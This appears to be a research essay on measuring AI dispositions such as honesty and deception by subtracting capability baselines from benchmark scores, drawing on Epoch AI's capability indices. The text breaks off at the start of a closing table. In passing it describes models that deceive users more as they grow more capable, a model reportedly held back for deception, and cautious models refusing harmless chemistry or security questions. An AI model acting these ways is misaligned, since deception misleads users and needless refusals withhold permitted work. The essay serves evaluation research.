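One cell is impossible because a score with a reliability of 0.80 can't correlate above √0.80 ≈ 0.89 with anything. The last row uses the median reliability that Ilić and Gignac found for their 12 tests. It shows that residuals from long, well-made benchmarks can be quite reliable even when the benchmarks depend heavily on capability.

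The middle row is more worrying. Its last cell is benchmark A from the introduction, where error made up more than half of the remainder. With a reliability of 0.47, this residual can't be expected to correlate above √0.47 ≈ 0.69 with any other measure, even a perfect measure of the disposition. Doubling the number of questions would raise the reliability to 0.64. These figures describe the best case, because real baselines contain error too.

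### Profiles and levels

When a factor is fitted to the same benchmarks it is used to predict, each model's residuals sum to roughly zero, as they did in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The residuals therefore show what a model is relatively good and bad at, but not how capable it is overall.

A baseline might be the plain average of ten benchmarks, three of which test honesty. If a developer makes its model more honest, and the three honesty scores rise by 10 points while the other seven stay the same, the average rises by 3 points. The model's residuals therefore rise by 7 points on the honesty tests and fall by 3 points on each of the others. The model now appears worse at mathematics for its capability, although its mathematics scores have not changed. If another developer's model improves by 10 points on all ten benchmarks, none of its residuals change, even on the honesty tests.

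A baseline built only from capability benchmarks avoids this. The first model's honesty residuals would rise by the full 10 points, and its other scores would be unaffected. So when honesty is the target, step 1 should leave out all the honesty tests, not just the one whose residual the researcher is computing.

### Residuals, partial correlations and smaller factors

Researchers use several related quantities to describe what remains after removing capability, and they support different conclusions.

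Each residual is for one model on one benchmark. It can show, for example, that a model scored six points higher than expected on an honesty test, but it includes the effects of everything peculiar to that test.

A partial correlation describes two benchmarks across the whole panel. It is the correlation between their residuals, and we can calculate it from three ordinary correlations:

r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

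If two honesty tests correlate 0.8 and 0.7 with capability and 0.65 with each other, capability alone accounts for a correlation of 0.56 between them. The partial correlation is 0.09 / 0.43 ≈ 0.21. The tests share a little variance that capability doesn't explain, but the partial correlation does not identify which models are honest.

A specific factor in a bifactor model leaves out whatever affects only one test, so it is a better candidate for a disposition than any single residual. But a researcher needs at least three honesty tests to estimate each test's loading on the specific factor without further assumptions, because two tests determine only the product of their loadings.

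Each principal component after the first captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, whether or not the result is interpretable. A large difference between two developers' products could account for the entire second component. A disposition that affects only two benchmarks could be spread over several components.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has studied the residuals of current models with three of these approaches, or close relatives of them. They all start from the same data as the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method to compare models that had not taken the same tests. Their equation is

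score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. This is the standard formula of item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. On the logit scale, it is the one-factor equation with the slope in place of the loading.

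Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared errors. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores and an average of seven per model. The equation doesn't fix the scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

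The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. In November 2026, Álvarez and Barry replaced the original fit with a Bayesian model that uses the same curve but gives better-justified uncertainty estimates (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

Two benchmarks from Epoch AI's *Methodology* show how the slope affects a residual. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If it scores 65% on both, its residual is +6 points on WeirdML and −7 on ARC-AGI.

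To standardise these residuals, we need to know how widely scores usually scatter around the curve. In the new version of the index, the standard deviation is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level. If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 9 points at an expected score of 72% but only 4.4 points at 95%. A shortfall of seven points is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the scale and fairly unusual near the top. Epoch AI calls σ_b noise, but it covers everything that a single capability number doesn't explain, including real specialisation. Dividing by it shows how unusual a residual is, not whether it would recur.

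Two results support using the index as a baseline. First, it predicts METR's time horizons, which were not among its inputs. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Second, the index predicts most benchmarks well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

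"General" capability in this index means whatever its benchmarks emphasise. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. If Epoch AI added many coding benchmarks, the index would give coding more weight, and a model especially good at coding would have a higher ECI and smaller coding residuals.

Ho and colleagues examined the residuals to see whether developers had optimised their models for different things. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the curve predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues called this "weak evidence" that Anthropic optimises more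 for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve images. Calling it weak is fair, because they selected these two benchmarks for how badly the curve fitted them.

### A worked example in mathematics

For an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI published models' ECIs next to their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Twelve configurations had an ECI between 138.0 and 139.4, so a baseline of general capability should predict similar scores for all of them. We can use the average of the other 11 as the prediction for each one, which avoids fitting a curve:

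| Configuration | ECI | Score | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (medium) | 139.2 | 74% | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 138.6 | 73% | +19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) | 139.4 | 71% | +17 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 138.6 | 64% | +9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking) | 139.2 | 58% | +3 |
| Grok 3 | 138.1 | 56% | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32K thinking) | 139.1 | 53% | −3 |
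| DeepSeek-R1 | 138.0 | 53% | −3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16K thinking) | 138.3 | 47% | −9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 138.4 | 42% | −15 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 | 40% | −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 | 36% | −21 |

The six Claude configurations average 46% and the other six 65%, although both groups have an average ECI of 138.6. The standard deviation of the scores is 13 points, so Claude Opus 4.1 has a standardised residual of −1.3. If each configuration had answered 50 questions once, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's unstandardised residual would run from about −33 to −1 points.

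These residuals are probably too small, because the index includes OTIS Mock AIME. Without it, Claude Opus 4.1 would have a higher ECI, and we would compare it with stronger models.

However, the three lowest scores in the table come from configurations with no budget for extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering), so the table doesn't show that Claude models are bad at mathematics. When Claude Opus 4.1 had such a budget, its ECI rose by only two points, to 140.6, but its mathematics score rose from 40% to 69%. Four models from other developers with ECIs between 140 and 141 averaged 75%. Extended thinking therefore reduced Claude Opus 4.1's gap to other developers' models of similar ECI from 25 points to 6. Because most of the apparent weakness came from a setting that the user can change, a report of an honesty residual should also state the setting used in the test.

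### The second component, "Claudiness"

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns across all the benchmarks at once. Epoch AI used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning settings, it kept the best score on each benchmark. It converted the scores to logits, filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models, and extracted principal components.

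The first component explained about half of the variance, much less than the 75% to 90% in several of the studies in the earlier table. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.25 for the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. The index's curves account for 86% of the variance in Ho and colleagues' data, but that figure includes differences in difficulty between benchmarks. A statistical model that predicts high scores on an easy test and low scores on a hard one explains some of this variance, even if it can't rank the language models on either test. Principal component analysis removes these differences by subtracting each benchmark's average first. The lower figure is the relevant one for studying residuals, and it leaves more room for other influences than the index's good fit suggests.

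In the borderline second component, these benchmarks had the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
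| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The five Claude models at the top ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest models were all from OpenAI, so we could equally describe the component as a contrast between two developers. The bottom five included both GPT-4o mini and the far more capable GPT-5, which suggests that the component is not just leftover general capability, since that would tend to separate them.

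The name "Claudiness" came only after the result, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction, because an analyst can try developers, subjects, release dates and test formats until one of them fits. Ten models from two developers are also weaker confirmation than ten independent models would be, as with the near-duplicates on leaderboards. The method of filling gaps may have made the Claude family look more uniform than it is, because a Claude model's missing scores are filled with the average of the most similar models, which may be other Claude models.

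Ho and colleagues also changed the description of Claudiness when they repeated it, to strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. But the seven benchmarks with the largest weights, which together account for over 80% of the total, include none of the ordinary coding benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot. The positive weights are mainly on benchmarks that test operating computers and completing long tasks. Coding may well be part of the same specialisation, but this component is not the best evidence for that.

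### Indices for mathematics and software engineering

Epoch AI later took a more direct approach, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, and grouped the benchmarks by subject. The method keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in one domain. If a model has a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, its mathematics scores are those we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The five-point gap acts as a residual for the whole domain. It is easier to interpret than a residual on one benchmark because some of the peculiarities of individual tests cancel out.

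Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* applied this method to Anthropic's models in May 2026. In most generations, including recent ones, Claude models had a higher software engineering index (SWE-ECI) than general ECI. Their Math-ECI was lower than their general ECI, but this gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point and earlier models had larger gaps.

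The results have since been extended to newer models. In September Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these figures:

| Model | General ECI | Math-ECI | SWE-ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead on the general ECI and three points behind in software engineering. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had a record general ECI of 174, but a higher general score does not show whether the gaps between domains have changed.

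The domain indices do not follow the first step of the procedure, because the benchmarks for mathematics and software engineering are also part of the general index. If a domain supplies a fraction f of the information in a model's general ECI, then approximately

domain − general = (1 − f) × (domain − everything else)

In the example with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, suppose mathematics benchmarks supply a third of the information in the general index. The model would then score 152.5 on the other benchmarks, so its lead in mathematics over them is 7.5 points, not 5. The cybersecurity index overlaps much less with the general index, which contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore added 34 to build the cybersecurity index, and still compares the result with the published general ECI.

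The overlap also means that the two findings about Claude are partly the same finding. A model that is unusually good at software engineering gets a higher general ECI, which makes its mathematics look weak by comparison, even if it is as good at mathematics as other developers' models. Likewise, a model that is unusually good at mathematics will look weaker at software engineering. We would have to compare Claude models' Math-ECIs directly with those of other leading models to learn whether Claude models are actually worse at mathematics. Testing whether they are worse at it than expected for their general capability would require a baseline that leaves out both mathematics and software engineering.

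The narrowing gap is ambiguous for a similar reason. Claude's mathematics may have improved faster than before, or its advantage in other areas may have shrunk. Epoch AI warns that its method scales every domain to rise at the same pace as the general index, so the indices can't show whether models in general have improved faster at mathematics or at software engineering. They can show that one model family has caught up relative to others.

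The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty. For GPT-5.5 Pro, Epoch AI gives a general ECI of 161.7 with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, or about three points either way. Claude Fable 5.1's software engineering index is also three points above its general ECI. We can't compare that gap directly with the interval, because a model's general and domain indices share some scores and errors, which partly cancel in the difference. We should instead calculate the gap in each simulated version of the data and take the interval of those gaps.

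Epoch AI produces such simulated versions by resampling each model's benchmark scores within the domain. This works poorly when a model has few scores. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in the domain on which the model scored between 5% and 95%. If a model has exactly two, each resample contains the first benchmark twice, the second twice, or one of each. The width of the interval then mostly reflects how far apart the two results are, so it is misleadingly narrow when they happen to agree.

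Ho and colleagues used a check that would also suit the domain indices. To look for signs that developers had trained for particular tests, they compared capability estimates from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with estimates from other benchmarks. The first set gave estimates 0.12 higher on their original scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 apart. They then split the benchmarks at random many times, and these splits often produced gaps as large (average p-value 0.22). A domain gap is more convincing if it is clearly larger than the gaps from random groups with the same number of benchmarks.

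The best evidence for Claude's strength in software engineering is that it recurs. A single three-point gap could be an accident, but most generations had a gap in the same direction, and Claude Fable 5.1 had one again after Epoch AI had published the pattern. Successive models are related, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from unrelated models, but the recurrence still tests the description in a way that the original component could not. The supposed weakness in mathematics has held up less well, with two recent models showing almost no gap. The mathematics and software engineering results also don't cover the vision and computer-use benchmarks, which made up nearly half the weight of the second component.

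Epoch AI's analyses therefore show that residuals can reveal a real and lasting difference between developers even when one factor dominates the scores, but that difference is mainly in skill. In an honesty test where an agent writes software and then has to report which parts work, a model that is better at software engineering than expected from its general ECI will have fewer failures to report and will find more of its own mistakes. It could have a positive honesty residual for that reason alone, so the baseline should include software engineering as well as general capability.

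## How a wrong baseline produces false residuals

A baseline is misspecified if it has the wrong inputs, the wrong curve or too much error, so that its residuals still contain capability. For example, a coding agent may score higher on honesty than the baseline predicts because it is more skilled and has fewer failures to report. The difference in score is real, but the residual is false because it reflects skill rather than honesty. Some baselines have the opposite fault and remove part of the disposition along with the capability.

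When a researcher fits a straight line by least squares, the residuals always have zero correlation with the capability measure in the baseline, even if that measure is poor. Checking for this correlation therefore doesn't help detect a wrong baseline. Leftover capability usually shows up in benchmarks outside the baseline or within a single model family.

### Noise in the baseline

Suppose an honesty test and a refusal test both have loadings of 0.8 on capability and share nothing else. They correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If we knew each model's true capability, removing it would leave a partial correlation of zero. In practice we have a capability measure with some error in it. If its reliability is 0.8, it correlates √0.8 ≈ 0.894 with true capability, and therefore 0.8 × 0.894 ≈ 0.716 with each test. The square of 0.716 is 0.512, so the partial correlation is

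(0.64 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.26

A researcher could easily take this for a weak "safety" disposition behind both tests, but all of it is leftover capability. For two tests with the same loading λ and a baseline with reliability r, the false correlation is

λ²(1 − r) / (1 − rλ²)

With loadings of 0.8, it falls to 0.15 at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.95.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33. Controlling for the ratings left a spurious correlation in 92%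 of 10,000 repeated simulations.

More data makes this worse, because a larger sample makes a false correlation easier to detect. In the example with honesty and refusal, a test at the usual 5% level would find a significant relation about 19% of the time with 20 models, 75% of the time with 100, and almost always with 400. Large panels from public leaderboards are therefore the most likely to produce false correlations that are statistically significant.

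Individual models' residuals are biased too. For each standard deviation that a model's true capability is above the mean, its honesty residual is too high by 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16 standard deviations on average. Leading models will therefore look a little more honest than they are, and weak models a little less honest.

Using one good benchmark as the baseline is about as bad as the example, which assumes a reliability of 0.8, even though many benchmarks reach 0.97. That higher figure measures how well a benchmark would agree with a similar set of questions, not how well it tracks general capability. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 shares only 81% of its variance with the general factor, even if it has no random error.

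When the baseline is wrong, the residuals tend to correlate with capability benchmarks that were not included in it. In an extreme case, Kearns's residuals after adjusting for model size still correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Averaging more benchmarks reduces the error. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying trait and the measurement error together. In the example, this amounts to dividing each test's correlation with the baseline by 0.894, which restores it to 0.8 and brings the partial correlation back to zero. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability.

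### A straight line through a curve

Suppose a model's score on a truthfulness test depends only on capability and follows the S-shaped curve σ. Seven models have capability levels from −3 to 3, and we fit a straight line to their scores:

| Capability | Actual score | Line's prediction | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | −0.4% | +5.1 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 16.4% | −4.5 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 33.2% | −6.3 |
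| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 66.8% | +6.3 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.6% | +4.5 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 100.4% | −5.1 |

No disposition affects these scores, but the residuals seem to show one. Fairly capable models look unusually truthful, and the most capable model looks untruthful. Someone who examined only the top three models would conclude that truthfulness declines at the frontier.

A second test can appear to confirm the mistake. If a refusal test has the same curve, its residuals will match those in the table exactly, and the perfect correlation will look like strong evidence of a shared disposition.

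This is one of the easier errors to spot, because the residuals curve when we plot them against capability, and here the line even predicts scores below 0% and above 100%. We can fix it by fitting an S-shaped curve or by converting the scores to logits first, with a lower limit for guessing where the test needs one. Ruan and colleagues let the lowest possible accuracy in their curves vary between 0% and 20%, although most of their fits put it at 0%. I would be wary of anything much more flexible with a small panel, because a curve that can bend to follow each of 20 models will also fit their dispositions and remove them from the residuals.

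### Knowledge tests as a baseline for agents

A precise baseline with the right curve can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers often adjust for MMLU or GPQA because nearly every model has a score on them, but these tests consist of questions and don't require a model to use tools or carry out a plan. Wang and colleagues used both tests to adjust agent-safety scores and warn that this limitation applies to their own results. In their panel, the two tests combined had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks.

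That leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose an agent-safety score depends on skill as an agent, with a correlation of 0.8, and on nothing else except noise. Knowledge correlates at 0.6 with agent skill, and so at 0.48 with the safety score. After removing knowledge, the correlation between the safety score and agent skill is

(0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.73

The adjustment has lowered it from 0.80 to 0.73. The researcher has "controlled for capability" and is still measuring mostly capability.

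The direction of the error depends on the scoring. Skilled agents will look too safe if a test gives credit for noticing a hidden malicious instruction, and too dangerous if it counts every failure to complete a harmful task as safe, as AgentHarm does.

We can detect the problem by correlating the residuals with a benchmark of the missing skill, such as Terminal-Bench. The best baseline for a harmful task is probably a harmless task that needs the same tools and about as many steps. For example, if a model reliably books flights but won't book one for a stalker, it is refusing, but we can't infer its disposition if it can't book flights at all.

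### A developer's speciality mistaken for a disposition

Adding coding and agent benchmarks to the baseline does not fully solve the problem if the researcher then reduces them all to one number. Suppose standardised scores on an honesty test follow

score = 0.7 × general factor + 0.4 × coding speciality + remainder

where the coding speciality is a model's strength in coding relative to its general level. One developer's models average +1 on it and another's average −1. After we subtract the general factor, the first developer's models score 0.8 standard deviations higher than the second's, even if their training for honesty was identical.

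This error will recur on new questions and in each developer's next model, because developers tend to keep their specialities. Epoch AI's second component separated Anthropic's models from OpenAI's, which shows that such differences between developers exist.

If the baseline is wrong, the gap should shrink or disappear on honesty tests that involve no code, and the residuals on the original test should correlate with those on ordinary coding benchmarks. Clustering by developer is not enough evidence, because developers also train their models' dispositions, and we would expect clusters even if the residuals measured honesty correctly.

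Adding the second factor to the baseline is the natural remedy, but it can also remove real variance in honesty. If the developer that specialises in coding also works harder on honesty, coding speciality and honesty will be correlated across the panel. With a correlation of 0.7, removing the coding speciality would remove about half of the real variance in honesty.

### Removing part of the disposition

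Removing real honesty in this way is a form of over-adjustment. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on animal-related risks for childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, describes over-adjustment as the inverse of uncontrolled confounding, because the analyst includes a variable that should have been left out.

With language models, over-adjustment can happen when a disposition changes the capability scores themselves. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test. The first guesses at the rest and scores 70%. The second says it doesn't know and scores 60%. A baseline will rate the second model 10 points less capable because of the honesty we want to measure. If honesty scores typically rise by half a point for each point of capability, the second model's predicted honesty score will be five points too low and its residual five points too high. If honesty scores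 typically fall as capability rises, its residual will be too low instead.

Refusals have the same effect when a cautious model declines harmless questions about chemistry or computer security in a capability benchmark. Evaluators should count refusals and admissions of ignorance separately from wrong answers, then compare models on questions that all of them attempted. If each model were scored only on the questions it answered, a model could raise its score by declining the hard ones.

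A training step can also improve capability and disposition together. Suppose capability has no effect on an honesty test, but the newest training methods improve both, so that capability and honesty correlate at 0.6 across the panel. In a regression, capability will appear to explain 36% of the variance in honesty, and a model one standard deviation above average on both will get an honesty residual of 0.4 instead of 1.

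Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, show how quickly adjustment can turn from helpful to harmful. They studied scores that computer programs give to answers, and removed the influence of surface features such as length. In their simulation, each score was the answer's true quality plus 1.2 times a surface feature plus noise. They measured how often the score ranked a good answer above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance:

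| Correlation between quality and the surface feature | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 | 0.933 | 0.737 |

Subtracting the feature removed irrelevant variation from the score when the feature was unrelated to quality, but removed information about quality when the two were closely related. The adjusted score was free of the feature in both cases, so separating a score from the baseline doesn't show that the residual measures what we want.

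Weon and Kang found the same pattern with real code, using three language models as judges that were good at telling correct programs from buggy ones. They selected samples in which the correct program was increasingly often the one with more comments. The judges' unadjusted performance hardly changed, but their scores appeared to depend more on comments, with the share of variance explained rising from zero to as much as 71%. Adjusting for comments seemed most necessary when correct programs always had more of them, but it also did the most damage there, reducing the judges' rate of preferring the correct program by 27 to 33 percentage points.

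For honesty scores, capability has the same role as the comments. A high correlation between capability and an honesty score could mean that the score mostly measures capability, or that more capable models really are more honest, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. In Weon and Kang's simulation, some harmful adjustments passed every check run beforehand. They recommend reporting an adjusted score alongside the original, never in place of it.

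Adjustment was more successful in an experiment that varied the surface feature separately. The experiment added or removed comments without changing what a program did, and tested a model that scores code for quality. The model picked the correct program 50.7% of the time when the buggy one had the comments, and 61.5% when the correct one did. Adjustment reduced this gap from 10.8 points to 3.7. The equivalent for honesty would be to change a model's capability without changing its honesty, which is much harder.

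A more practical approach is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Each fine-tuned model answers the same questions as the model it started from, so faults that were already present cancel out. The paper reports changes in eight behaviours and lists changes in capability and refusal alongside them, without subtracting them from the behaviour changes. A reader could see, for example, that training made a model eight points more honest and five points more capable. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for commercial models because developers seldom release the earlier version.

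Whether to adjust also depends on the question. We should adjust for the type of training when estimating how capability affects honesty, since training influences both. But if we want the total effect of a training method on honesty, we should not adjust for capability, because part of the effect may come through it. Epidemiologists call such a variable a mediator, and *Not always towards the null* discusses the bias from adjusting for one, which, as the title indicates, can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it.

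Psychologists face a similar problem when they study metacognition, which includes how well people judge their own answers. They commonly control for performance on the underlying task, but *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues that controlling for performance merely because it correlates with metacognition can introduce bias as easily as remove it. The same objection applies to tests of whether a language model knows what it doesn't know.

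### When the disposition depends on capability

Subtracting capability is the wrong operation for some dispositions, which may include deception, even with perfect data. To deceive someone over a long task, a model has to keep track of what that person believes, notice which facts would give it away and keep its story consistent. A weak model might never deceive anyone because it can't do these things, and a stronger model with the same training might deceive people regularly.

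Suppose a weak model deceives users in 2% of test cases and a strong one in 20%. A baseline fitted to the whole panel predicts 3% and 19%. The residuals are −1 and +1 points, so the models look almost the same, although one deceives users ten times as often. If deception rose with capability in the same way for every developer, all the residuals would be near zero and the method would not detect the problem.

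Even if greater capability fully explained the extra deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI reportedly held back, users would still receive more false reports. Anyone deciding whether to release a model therefore needs the deception rate before it is adjusted for capability.

The residual shows only whether a model deceives more than others of similar capability, which can be useful for comparing developers' training methods. Researchers can also measure ability and disposition separately, by first testing whether a model can deceive when a game requires it, then how often it deceives without being asked. Among models that pass the first test, differences in the second are better evidence of disposition than a residual from a general capability score.

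### Families and generations with different slopes

So far, one line or curve has described every model in the panel. Suppose instead that a truthfulness test covers a subject that is common in one family's training data and rare in another's. Scores rise by 10 points per standard deviation of capability in the first family and don't rise at all in the second. Both families average 70% and have the same spread of capability, so a line fitted to all the models rises by 5 points per standard deviation.

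At two standard deviations above average, the line predicts 80%. The first family's model scores 90% and gets a residual of +10, while the second family's scores 70% and gets −10. At two standard deviations below average, the signs reverse. The families differ only in their training data, but we might wrongly conclude that one developer's models become more truthful as they grow and the other's become less truthful.

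Pooling generations can cause trouble even if the slopes are equal. In the next example, scores rise by 5 points per standard deviation in both generations, but the newer models lose 15 points because they give longer answers and the test has a word limit:

| Generation | Capability | Score | Pooled prediction | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | −2 | 60% | 61.5% | −1.5 |
| Older | −1 | 65% | 62.0% | +3.0 |
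| Older | 0 | 70% | 62.5% | +7.5 |
| Newer | 0 | 55% | 62.5% | −7.5 |
| Newer | 1 | 60% | 63.0% | −3.0 |
| Newer | 2 | 65% | 63.5% | +1.5 |

The pooled line is almost flat, so subtracting it removes little of capability's effect on the scores. The residuals are uncorrelated with capability across all six models, but within each generation they rise by 4.5 points per standard deviation of capability. Plotting each family or generation separately makes this trend visible.

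Real panels probably contain both kinds of difference. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and safety was positive within some developers' models and negative within others'. Any baseline that uses training compute has this problem. Ruan and colleagues' method avoids that version of the problem, but they tested their shared curves mainly on tasks that measure ability, so one curve may not fit every developer's scores for honesty or refusal.

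Giving each family its own slope fixes the first example. When there are few models per family, a multilevel model is safer because it pulls each family's slope towards the average slope across families unless the data clearly support a different one. Researchers can then compare developers at a stated level of capability. Giving each family its own average as well would fix the second example, but it would erase any real difference in honesty between developers. A better solution would be to find out why the newer models score lower and rerun the test without the word limit.

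### Training for the test

The capability scores themselves may be misleading. The best-known reason is contamination, where test questions or answers leak into the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a broader and more legitimate practice, in which developers prepare a model for the kind of task in a benchmark without using any of its questions. They might add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results.

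*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a small classifier to score pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, and keeps the top 10% of the text by default.

Preparing a model for particular benchmarks can distort its residuals in either direction. Suppose a developer prepares its model for the benchmarks in the baseline, such as mathematics tests, and this raises the model's estimated capability by half a standard deviation. If honesty scores rise by 8 points per standard deviation of capability, the model's predicted honesty score rises by 4 points. If its actual honesty score stays the same, its residual falls by 4 points and it looks less honest. If the developer prepares the model for the honesty test instead, the residual rises and the model looks more honest.

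Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. With the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models. They then trained every model on the same relevant examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests.

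That result could mean the newer models had simply had more practice. To check, the researchers gave copies of the older models extra practice and compared them with the originals. The practice created gaps of 9 and 22 points, similar to those between the generations. Training both the copies and the originals on the task then removed the gaps.

Their most useful result for residuals is that the newer models' advantage depended on the question format. The usual method for ARC and HellaSwag checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no clear advantage when scored this way, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. The newer models' lead on MMLU almost vanished without the list of options. The newer models had become better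 at multiple choice, and memorised answers can't easily explain these differences because the questions were the same in both formats.

A multiple-choice honesty test with a baseline of open-ended benchmarks would favour models with more practice at multiple choice. We can check for this by giving the test in two formats and seeing whether the residuals change.

Unequal practice can also look like a difference between model families. Before the extra training, every Pythia model scored at about chance on the two benchmarks, and Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute at about the same rate. A baseline fitted to the original scores would have given the families different slopes that had little to do with their underlying potential.

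Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 models, and then tested them on the held-out questions. After fine-tuning, the model rankings were much more similar across benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and the second's fell from 13% to 7%.

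About half of the second component's share disappeared once all the models had the same preparation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in ordinary scores may reflect exposure to particular tasks during training. This makes it riskier to interpret a second factor as a skill, and riskier still to interpret it as a disposition. The evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it may not apply to today's commercial reasoning models.

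Preparing every model equally is a good way to correct the baseline, but not to measure honesty. Fine-tuning every model on examples of honest answers would teach them all to give such answers and erase the differences we want to measure. Fine-tuning on other tasks might also change a model's dispositions, so the safest design is to estimate capability from fine-tuned copies and measure honesty on the original model.

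Tuning every model equally before the test is often impossible, because many benchmarks have no training questions and some companies make it hard for customers to fine-tune their models. *Leaderboard Incentives* makes a theoretical case for equal tuning, proving that under mild conditions it leads to a stable outcome in which the leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality.

Searching training data for test questions is a weaker safeguard. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This can find copied or paraphrased questions, but a model can have practiced a type of task extensively without seeing any of the test questions. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they have to rely on new questions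 and unfamiliar formats.

### Signs and remedies

| Error | Visible sign | Remedy |
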